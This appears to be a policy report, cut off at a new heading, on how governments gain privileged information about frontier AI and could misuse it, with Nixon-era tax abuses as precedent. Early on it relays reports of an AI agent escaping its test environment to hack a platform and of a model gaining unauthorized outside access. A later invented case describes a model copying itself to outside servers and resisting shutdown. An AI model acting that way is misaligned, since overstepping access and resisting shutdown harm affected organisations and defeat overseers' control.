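# How governments could misuse privileged information about frontier AI

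## What governments know about frontier AI and how they learn it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The handful of companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called developers or labs. The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. To find out what a model can do, developers or outside testers run capability evaluations, which are scored sets of tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network.

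Governments want to know what frontier AI developers are building, what it can do and how people use it. Frontier models can find unknown flaws in software, and officials want to fix those flaws before attackers find them. Developers also sometimes lose control of their own systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Without its own information about these systems, a government has to take the developer's word that such incidents will not happen again.

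Visibility also gives officials privileged information, which is non-public information that a government has because of its role as overseer, tester or trusted customer. They could use it to protect the public, but also to pressure a developer, help a favored competitor, or spy. How much harm they could do depends first on what information they receive and how they receive it.

### Testing agreements with CAISSI

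The longest-running American channel is a small body in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces to a 2023 Biden executive order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The federal government has since adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a change described in November in Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

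CAISSI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to be the industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It cannot compel developers to do anything. CAISSI sees developers' unreleased work, and it also promotes the US industry against foreign competitors. Its staff assess foreign systems, argue abroad against "burdensome" regulation of American technology, and work for US dominance of international standards.

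Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first security testing agreements in August 2024, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to do so, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

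By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because evaluators cannot measure how well a model could carry out dangerous requests if it refuses them. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Knowledge of the models also reaches agencies outside the Commerce Department, whose evaluators may take part through a task force called TRAINS. Its members, according to NIST, include the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. More than ten agencies belonged to it by May 2026.

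### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The NSA has a much larger role in the newer federal channel. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted on the design of the process.

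The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, with operators of critical infrastructure in mind. Because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public release, the government's lead over the public can be much longer than a month.

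The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The word "use" would allow a rule on what agencies may do with a model once they have it, but the order contains no such rule, so officials have to write one. The requirements also apply only to access, and no similar language covers the earlier step, in which a developer describes an unfinished model to find out whether it qualifies. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law.

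Nothing in Section 3 of the order "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This denies agencies a new power but doesn't restrict the powers they already have under other laws, so it is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that commentators often describe. The difference mattered in practice within weeks, when Anthropic withdrew access to two frontier models over a Commerce Department directive, an episode mentioned in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Participation under the order is voluntary, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

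Outsiders can check little of this. The NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that "covered model" has no public definition. The administration finalized the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

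A less noticed part of the order, in Section 2, set up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and willing companies find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. It covers flaws that AI finds in everyone else's software, so the agencies involved learn early where computer systems are open to attack.

### Compulsory reporting

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required AI developers to report to the US government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model performed in adversarial safety tests. Owners of very large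 computing clusters had to report their location and size. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act remains law, so a later president could restore the reporting requirements without Congress.

States have partly filled the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law trusts developers to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Large developers publish a safety framework. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks they see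 in their internal use of their models. The state exempts these filings from its public records law, but it may pass incident reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and places an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a comparable framework.

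The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a Europe-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly and demand access for that purpose through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's AI Office carries out this work. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

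The EU's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than thirty recipients and that misleading answers could bring a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient, according to an account relayed by Bot Mutiny. An American tester in the same position could only ask again, because developers give it information voluntarily. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or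 recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

### The UK institute and government purchasing

Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with the leading developers since 2023 and tests models before release, but it has no statutory right of access to them, so Anthropic was able to launch Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organizations did receive access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute sees this as the start of a trend, arguing in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI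 as a security asset. If he is right, allied governments will see only as much of American models as Washington and the developers allow.

Governments also learn about frontier AI by buying it. A vendor that wants federal approval for a cloud service must document its security controls in detail, and the buying agency learns the vendor's prices and terms from the contract. The agency then learns from using the model what it does well and badly in real work. Purchasing and testing are also becoming more closely linked. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, to support evaluation during procurement. In May 2026 the White House was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*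 (2026).

| Channel | Recipient | Content | Legal basis | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | CAISSI, with evaluators from other agencies | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Voluntary agreement | Active |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA, Treasury, CISA and others | Cyber capabilities; access up to 30 days before trusted partners | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Framework finalized in August 2026 |
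| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | State law | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York Department of Financial Services | Safety protocols; incident reports | State law | Due in force January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | EU AI Office | Documents and answers; access to the model and source code | EU law | Enforceable since August 2026 |
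| UK testing | AI Security Institute | Models before release | Voluntary agreement | Active, but without Mythos 5.1 before its launch |
| Purchasing | Buying agencies | Security documents, prices, experience of use | Contract and procurement law | Active |
| Executive Order 14110 | US Commerce Department | Training runs, protection of weights, test results | Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |

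### Five kinds of information

What arrives through these channels falls into five kinds, and they differ in how useful they would be to an official with bad intentions.

Most of the channels exist to reveal models' capabilities. An official who has seen the test results can know that a model is able to break into a certain class of system, perhaps months before the market or a foreign government does.

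Knowledge of security weaknesses is more sensitive. Some of it concerns the developer, such as how well it guards its weights or which prompts defeat a model's safeguards. Some concerns third parties, such as the flaws that pass through the clearinghouse. An agency that knows of an unpatched flaw can help fix it or use it to spy, and the NSA does both kinds of work.

A developer that offers a government 30 days of access before a launch also reveals when the launch will be. Axios reports that in June 2026 the White House knew the capabilities of an unreleased OpenAI model and asked the company to limit the release.

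Commercial secrets include training methods, computing budgets, source code and customer lists. The EU has the broadest powers to obtain them. American testers can also learn a good deal, since a skilled evaluator who uses an unreleased model for a long time learns something about how its developer built it.

Data about users is the scarcest of the five kinds of information. The AI Office has asked developers how they monitor the use of their models, but that request does not cover users' conversations. Incident reports may identify a victim or a suspect account. Police can obtain a named person's chats with a warrant, but that power comes from criminal law rather than AI oversight.

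### Information, access and publication

A government can know what a model can do without being able to use it. A report that a model can find flaws in banking software may alarm officials, but it does not enable them to break into a bank. With the model itself they could try, and a version without safeguards would not refuse. The developer's ability to monitor and stop use also depends on the type of access. A tester who sends queries through the developer's servers leaves records there, and the developer can cut the connection. A government with a copy of the weights could keep running the model unobserved. Executive Order 14409 refers only to "access" and does not specify which type.

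Testing tends to push governments toward deeper access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models grow more sophisticated to help developers find security problems. So limiting governments to written reports would remove much of the danger but also much of the value, because a government that cannot run a model has to rely on the developer's account of it. The British institute was in roughly that position with Mythos 5.1. It could know that the model existed and read what Anthropic published, but it could not test the model before launch.

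Information disclosed to a government doesn't always become public, either. SB 53 requires both published frameworks and confidential incident reports. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models from companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, but its announcement in May gave only the number of its pre-release evaluations, without results. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published account of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The joint commitment that six companies made at the White House in September 2026 calls for outside audits and for a board-level committee to review internal reports, but no enforcement mechanism was announced (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Officials can't misuse findings that stay with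 a company's board, but the public can't check them either.

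## What counts as misuse

Governments often reuse information, and much of that reuse is harmless. If a tester learns of a software flaw from a developer's model and warns a hospital about it, the tester is using the developer's secret for a new purpose, but few people would object. A definition of misuse has to distinguish cases like this from worrying ones.

### Privileged information and misuse

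Whether information is privileged depends on how the government got it and whether it is still secret. An official who reads a draft of a developer's safety report holds privileged information until the developer publishes the report. Information a spy agency gets by tapping a developer's phones is not privileged in this sense, because the agency did not get it as an overseer, tester or trusted customer. Inferences also count if they depend on privileged access, as when an evaluator works out a launch date from the pace of testing.

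US ethics rules contain a similar definition. The Office of Government Ethics (2018) defines nonpublic information as information that an employee "gains by reason of Federal employment" and knows, or should know, that the public does not have. Employees may not use it improperly to further their own private interest or anyone else's. In one of the rule's examples, an official reviewing bids for an Army contract sees Alpha Corporation's production methods and may not use them to help Beta Company bid for a Navy contract. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed use of nonpublic information among the ethics standards in August 2026. But the rule covers individuals who seek a private advantage. Preventing an agency from using a developer's secrets to punish it for criticizing the president would require a broader prohibition.

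In this report, officials misuse privileged information when they use it for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it, unless they have separate legal authority that a court or legislature can review. Using it for partisan or private gain is always misuse, whatever legal authority they have. "Use" includes acting on the information, passing it on, timing a decision based on it, and threatening to do any of these.

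EU courts apply a similar idea to official powers. In the Esedra case, which Nordic Procurement Enforcement excerpts, the court said that an authority misuses its powers when it uses them for a purpose other than the one for which it received them. Officials often have several motives at once, and a judgment that Lexploria summarizes requires "objective, relevant and consistent evidence" that the improper aim was the exclusive or main one. A developer would struggle to meet that standard if the evidence were classified.

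### Four tests

Four questions help in applying the definition to a particular act.

The purpose test is whether officials used the information for the reason that justified collecting it. The result depends heavily on how narrowly that reason was written. If an agreement provides for "testing for cyber risks", an agency that uses the results to plan tariffs has plainly departed from it, whereas almost anything the Pentagon does will fit an agreement that provides for "national security". The purpose is also harder to identify at the Commerce Department's testing center, which tests American companies' models and also promotes American industry abroad.

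The dependence test is whether the government could have acted without the information. If it could have done the same thing at the same time, the act may still be an abuse of power, but privileged information did not make it possible. Often the act depends partly on the information, because it let officials move earlier or choose a more vulnerable target.

A government is even-handed if it would treat a politically friendly firm with the same test results the same way. Unequal treatment is evidence of partisan or private gain. This standard is hard to apply when only a handful of companies build frontier models, because there are few firms to compare, and a government that exploited every developer equally would still meet it.

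The review test is whether a court or legislature can learn of the act, examine the evidence, and stop the act or punish the officials responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* says citizens can contest official decisions only if officials give reasons that the public can debate, everyone has an equal opportunity to object, and impartial forums exist to hear the objections. Classified testing can't fully meet the first condition. A closed court or an intelligence committee can partly make up for this, provided its members see the same evidence as the officials they oversee.

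The four tests check different things, so failing three of them does not by itself make an act misuse. The purpose test shows whether officials have departed from the original justification, and the review test shows whether they have the kind of authority that could excuse the departure. Unequal treatment is a sign of improper gain. The dependence test distinguishes misuse of information from other abuses of power.

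### Problems that resemble misuse

A regulation is not misuse just because a company strongly dislikes it. When the EU's AI Office demands documents to check whether a developer complies with the AI Act, and then fines it for failing to comply, the office has used the documents for the purpose it stated.

Governments can also coerce companies without any secret knowledge. For example, a president could threaten to cancel a developer's contracts unless it changes its policies. The White House's June 2026 request that OpenAI limit a release is harder to classify because officials already knew what the unreleased model could do.

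Accidental leaks and foreign theft are failures of security rather than misuse. In one of the ethics office's examples, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee accidentally includes an exempt document in a public release. The employee has not broken the rule, even if someone else later exploits the document. A government that loses a developer's weights to foreign hackers may do the developer more damage than any corrupt official could, but its own officials have not used the weights, so the remedy is better security rather than limits on use. An official who deliberately leaks test results to damage a company, however, is misusing them.

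In regulatory capture, the influence runs from companies to the government. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) describes it as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Capture need not involve corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that regulators who know much less than the firms they oversee find it hard not to defer to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also lists this gap in knowledge among the conditions that make capture more likely in AI. Officials with their own test results depend less on what companies tell them, which reduces the risk of capture, but they also have more information to misuse.

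In political science, "state capture" usually means companies capturing the state, but the term causes confusion because it sounds like a state capturing companies. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, contrast the familiar picture of a bureaucrat extorting bribes from defenseless firms with cases in which firms control the state. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, recalls that the idea came from studying the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s. Powerful business leaders there paid officials to bend existing rules and also shaped the laws themselves, often by legal means.

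Scholars have since widened the term "state capture" to include capture by political leaders and parties, and South African investigators used it to examine the relationship between former President Jacob Zuma and the Gupta family. Even in this wider sense, the term refers to control of a public institution, so it doesn't cover officials who use secrets to gain power over a private developer. But the two can occur together, since a developer that had captured a testing agency could use it to obtain its rivals' secrets.

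### Contextual integrity

The purpose test rests on the idea that information remains subject to the rules of the setting in which someone shared it. Nissenbaum (2004) developed this idea as a theory of privacy in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. On her account, people can share information without violating privacy, provided they follow the norms of its setting, such as medicine, education or friendship.

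Nissenbaum's later paper, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions on sharing it, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of these can break the norm that governs the flow. If the US Census Bureau gave raw census answers to immigration authorities, it would break the norms of the census, which exclude that recipient, even though the answers themselves had not changed.

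Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, but the same analysis works for a model's test results, which are not personal. For example, a developer sends results to a government tester in confidence, for security testing. If the tester forwards them to a trade negotiator, both the recipient and the condition of sharing change.

Misuse is harder to identify when an agency keeps the information to itself but uses it for a new purpose, because none of the five features needs to change. The NSA might be told about a software flaw so that it can fix it, then use the flaw to spy. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add "use" as a sixth feature, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The addition seems essential for AI oversight, where a single agency may both defend networks and attack them.

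The theory also explains why misuse harms others besides the company whose information is misused. Patients who fear that their medical records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Ball similarly argues that AI firms will share sensitive information only if they trust that neither the regulator nor another agency will use it against them. A single breach, even one useful to the government, could greatly reduce what it can learn from firms later.

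The main objection to the theory is that it relies too much on existing norms. Nissenbaum acknowledges that it favors established practice, and that critics may see established practice as whatever suits the powerful. Frontier AI testing also has few settled norms, because the first US agreements date only from August 2024. If agencies used test results a little more broadly each year, uses that were once breaches could become normal. Nissenbaum does not treat every breach as wrong, and proposes weighing the interests involved, wider political values and the purposes of the setting. But officials who can choose how much weight to give "security" will usually be able to justify a breach. A purpose written into the agreement or statute before any information is shared is harder to stretch, so the definition of misuse refers to the justification for collecting the information and not to custom.

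### Domination

Misuse requires someone to act, but people might object to a government's power over developers even before anyone uses it. Philip Pettit's work on freedom explains why. In a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, people are free to the extent that no one else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Pettit calls the lack of this freedom domination. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave's daily life may be tolerable, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind at any moment.

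Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains a person's domination by starting from particular choices, each a set of options that are up to that person. A developer can choose to launch a model now, later or never. Officials who know the launch date and the model's weaknesses could interfere with that choice in ways outsiders could not. If no rule restrains the officials, the developer has a reason to avoid offending them, even if they never make a threat.

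Power can be discretionary without being arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which has wide discretion but must answer for the goals it pursues and the means it uses. Some philosophers hold that power stops being arbitrary when it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Others, including Pettit, require that the people subject to the power share in controlling it. The US threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified, so it fits poorly with the requirement that everyone concerned know the rules.

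Some critics reply that domination is just an obscure name for the risk of interference. On this view, little is wrong if officials are very unlikely to abuse a developer's secrets. Pettit answers that only reducing a master's power, not making him kinder, brings freedom. This matters here because honest officials leave office, and their successors will have access to the same information.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises a more serious objection. Simpson argues that citizens escape their government's domination only if they are strong enough to resist it, and that a people that strong could also dominate any individual. Oversight of AI testing has the same problem, because a committee strong enough to stop the NSA from misusing a developer's secrets must see those secrets itself. Simpson's argument counts against any promise to eliminate domination, but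 it is weaker against the aim of reducing it, because domination comes in degrees. A committee that can stop an operation but cannot run one has much less power over a developer than the agency does.

### Four invented cases

The tests give different answers in these four cases, none of which is real.

| Case | Purpose | Dependence on the information | Even-handedness | Review | Misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
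| An evaluator passes a finding to a cyber-offense unit | Fails | High | Passes | Varies | Yes, without separate authority |
| An official tips off a rival firm | Fails | High | Fails | Fails in practice | Yes |
| Officials get a release delayed until after an election | Disputed | Partial | Disputed | Fails | Depends on scope and motive |
| The government takes over a dangerous model | Passes | High | Passes if friends get the same treatment | Mostly afterwards | No, while the danger lasts |

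In the first case, an evaluator sees an unreleased model find a flaw in a widely used internet router. She tells the manufacturer and a military unit that breaks into foreign networks. The unit exploits the flaw before the manufacturer can issue a patch. The developer had agreed to defensive testing, so the disclosure to the unit fails the purpose test. The even-handedness test doesn't settle the case, because the unit would have used a flaw found by any company's model. The answer depends on review. The evaluator has misused the information if her only authority is an internal memo, but not if a statute lets the unit receive such findings and an intelligence committee can examine the operation. A legislature may legitimately decide that the intelligence justifies leaving the router's users exposed, and developers who object can stop volunteering their models. Some readers will still think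 this too lenient, since the users are exposed whether or not the disclosure is authorized.

The tip-off is the easiest case to judge. An official learns that a developer will launch in three weeks and tells a friend at a rival company, which then moves its own launch forward. A court could punish this if it were discovered, but neither friend has any reason to report it. The case closely resembles the ethics office's example of Alpha and Beta, and no statute could excuse it because the gain is private.

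When an official asks a developer to delay a model until after an election, the main difficulty in judging whether this is misuse is the official's motive. In September of an election year, for example, government tests might show that an unreleased model writes unusually persuasive political messages, and a White House aide might phone the developer to ask it to wait until after the vote. The aide may want to protect the election, or may fear that the model will help the opposition. Evidence of motive would include whether the test results support the worry and whether the aide also called a politically friendly firm with a similar model. But a phone call leaves a court with almost nothing to examine, especially if the developer agrees to the delay.

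The request would be misuse, even if the aide sincerely wanted a fair vote, if the testing agreement covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons. Protecting an election would be a new purpose, and a phone call is not reviewable legal authority. The same sincere request would be legitimate under a broader agreement.

In the takeover case, testers discover that a model is copying itself to outside servers and resisting shutdown. The developer refuses to act, and the president orders officials to take control of its data centers. That decision depends entirely on privileged information, but the dependence is not a sign of wrongdoing. Testers collected the information to detect this kind of danger, so using it to stop the danger is not misuse, even if no court can examine the evidence in time.

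That result shows a limit of the definition. The definition requires separate, reviewable authority only when the purpose changes, so a takeover that no court could review would still not count as misuse of information. It might be illegal for other reasons. It would also be a clear case of domination, because a government that can take over a company on evidence no one else may see has arbitrary power, even if its reasons are good this time. The purpose can also change later. If officials keep the model running for intelligence work after the danger has passed, they need new authority, and continuing without it counts as misuse.

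## Why private knowledge could make a government more dangerous

Officials who know more about frontier AI can regulate it better, but they may also find it easier to abuse their power over the companies that build it. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Oversight gives officials knowledge about developers that other people lack.
2. This knowledge makes pressuring a developer, or taking it over, more rewarding, cheaper or better timed.
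3. Officials have the legal and economic means to act.
4. The checks on officials sometimes fail.

If all four are true, oversight will sometimes lead to abuses that less informed officials would not have tried or could not have carried out. The argument does not establish how often this will happen, or that governments should know less, since ignorance is also dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that if officials cannot see what a developer is doing, it could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew the model existed.

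### How much more officials know

Government testers in the United States already use some models before anyone else outside the developer can. Closer oversight would give the government more knowledge that the public lacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers ways to monitor the chips that run AI. A government body that monitored these chips could learn a great deal about companies and the wider population, and might also gain control over which AI projects go ahead. Even if its staff never abused that access, outsiders would have a reason to infiltrate the body.

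Private knowledge about a model's capabilities and launch date is fairly shallow and soon goes stale, which limits the danger. Developers understand their own models better than any tester does, rivals can test a model once it is on sale, and a launch date is no longer useful after the launch. Knowledge of unpatched software flaws and of how a developer protects its weights can stay secret and useful for much longer. Even a secret that lasts two weeks can be enough to cause harm if the developer is most vulnerable during that time.

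### A toy model of a threat

An official who cares only about results will make a threat when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the harm from lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of the developer's cooperation.

Suppose an official wants a developer to reserve a new model for government use. The gain would be 10, the downside of threatening the developer is 4, and the chance that it gives in is 0.3. The expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 4, so the threat is not worth making. Then the official learns from a tester that the developer will launch the model in two weeks and badly needs the revenue. A delay would now hurt the company so much that the chance of it giving in rises to 0.6. The expected gain becomes 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than 4, so the threat is worth making.

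Further testing may then show that the model is weaker than officials thought and worth only 5 to them. The expected gain falls to 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the threat is no longer worthwhile. Better information can therefore lead officials either to threaten a developer or to leave it alone.

Whether testing makes threats more common depends on what officials would have believed without it. Suppose the chance of success is still 0.6 and the cost is still 4, and that half of all new models are worth 10 and half are worth 5. Officials who cannot test a model will value it at the average, 7.5. Their expected gain from a threat is 4.5, which is more than the cost, so they threaten every developer. Officials who can test will threaten only the half whose models are worth 10, because the expected gain from a model worth 5 is 3, which is less than the cost.

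Now suppose only a quarter of models are worth 10. The average value is 6.25 and the expected gain is 3.75, so officials who cannot test never make a threat, while those who can test threaten a quarter of developers. Testing halves the number of threats when good models are common and creates threats when good models are rare. In both cases it leaves officials better off by an average of 0.5 per developer. An official who wanted to coerce developers would therefore want test results even if they led to fewer threats.

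The model leaves out how other developers would respond to such a threat. They may also share less. The prospect of losing that information should deter officials who expect to need developers' cooperation for years, but it will have less effect on an official about to leave office.

### Coercion without secrets

The most serious objection to the argument is that a determined government can coerce a developer without private knowledge. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts a supplier's use in government work. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, describes this as a very public fight. The dispute concerned Anthropic's terms rather than anything a tester had found.

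Public events can also prompt calls for a government takeover of AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* traces talk of nationalizing AI to the launch of ChatGPT and, more recently, to Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release.

These examples show that governments don't need privileged information to coerce developers. In the toy model, if making a threat took 2 from the government's payoff, the government would make it even with a 0.3 chance of success. Private knowledge matters most when officials want something from a developer but not enough to fight for it publicly.

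In September 1970, Tom Huston, an aide to President Nixon, wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to act against left-wing organizations. In a White House memo quoted in Time's *More Evidence*, he advised that the IRS could do by administrative action what the government "cannot do in a courtroom via criminal prosecutions". This route was appealing because it was quieter. The IRS could open an audit without explaining itself, whereas prosecutors would have had to prove their case in public.

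A government can also use secret test results to justify taking control of an AI lab. Outsiders cannot check that justification, because only the company and the officials who have seen the results know whether the risk is real. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that once people treat frontier models as high-risk capabilities that need monitoring and controlled access, the distance between corporate and state governance "narrows sharply".

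But good information can also prevent unnecessary force. *Radical Optionality* points out that governments are tempted to delay because experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and what risks it will bring. A government that delays and then faces an emergency may seize a whole company when a narrow order about one model would have been enough. The second premise is therefore true of some officials in some situations, and visibility could make governments either more or less dangerous overall.

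### The means to act

Officials can use contracts, export controls and emergency powers to act on what they learn. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that three of the Defense Production Act's seven titles are still in force, and the executive branch could use them to regulate AI hardware and the creation and spread of AI. A government can also direct a company without buying it. *Soft Nationalization*, a forum post on how Washington might control AI labs, describes plausible futures in which the government controls the uses of AI that affect national security while owning little or none of the labs.

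People usually reply that these powers are weaker in practice. As jhallard notes, it is still unclear how the Defense Production Act could have applied to Anthropic's terms of service, and a lab whose researchers resign in protest may be worth little to the government that takes it over. Both points make a full takeover less attractive, but they offer less protection against threats, because a company with a launch in two weeks has to decide whether to comply long before a court can rule.

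Only the fourth premise can be tested against history. In each of the four cases below, the US government collected information or gained access for a legitimate reason, and critics later accused officials of exploiting it.

### Tax files under Nixon

Americans are legally required to file tax returns, so the IRS has financial information about almost every household. In 1969, after the White House and members of Congress complained that the IRS was doing too little about activist groups, the agency set up a secret unit, the Special Service Staff. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a Senate report on the intelligence agencies, the unit examined 8,000 people and 3,000 groups because of their politics, without specific evidence that they had broken tax law. Many of the names came from the FBI. The targets included the Ford Foundation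 and fifty branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization. At the Church Committee's hearing in October 1975, a senator also named the American Library Association and the Conservative Book Club.

The IRS also gave tax returns to the FBI and the CIA without requiring a specific reason for each request. It could not judge whether a request was proper, and it had no basis for limiting how the agency used the return. The FBI obtained returns for COINTELPRO, its covert program against political groups, and tried to disrupt its targets' lives by getting the IRS to audit them. The Commerce Department's testing center would have the same weakness if it shared test results with other agencies without asking why they wanted them.

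The White House also wanted files on individuals. In early 1970 Nixon's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, obtained a report on the tax affairs of Gerald Wallace, the brother of Nixon's political rival George Wallace. Time reports that someone at the highest level of the White House leaked it to a newspaper columnist, apparently to damage George Wallace's chances of re-election in Alabama. In September 1971 Nixon was recorded telling an aide to have the IRS audit three Democratic senators who might run against him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Playing the IRS card*.

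On 11 September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave IRS Commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of the president's "enemies" to audit. The White House had expected Walters to cooperate, according to Tax Notes, a publication on tax policy. But he and Treasury Secretary George Shultz refused to order the audits, despite further pressure from Dean. Their refusal was a check on the White House, but a different commissioner might have agreed.

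Accounts differ on what ended the Special Service Staff. The Church Committee credits Donald Alexander, who became commissioner in 1973 and abolished the unit when he learned of it. *Stealth and Taxes*, an article in *Time*, says the IRS disbanded it three days after the magazine revealed the unit's files, having started to investigate because of Dean's allegations. Both accounts may be true. Tax Notes reports that the White House's own role came out through the Watergate investigations. Those began with a burglary, so the public learned of the tax abuses largely because of an unrelated crime.

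The Kennedy administration had done this before Nixon's. In 1961 the IRS began auditing right-wing organizations that President Kennedy had criticized, and the Church Committee found that the audits grew into a plan to investigate 10,000 tax-exempt groups.

### Census records of Japanese Americans

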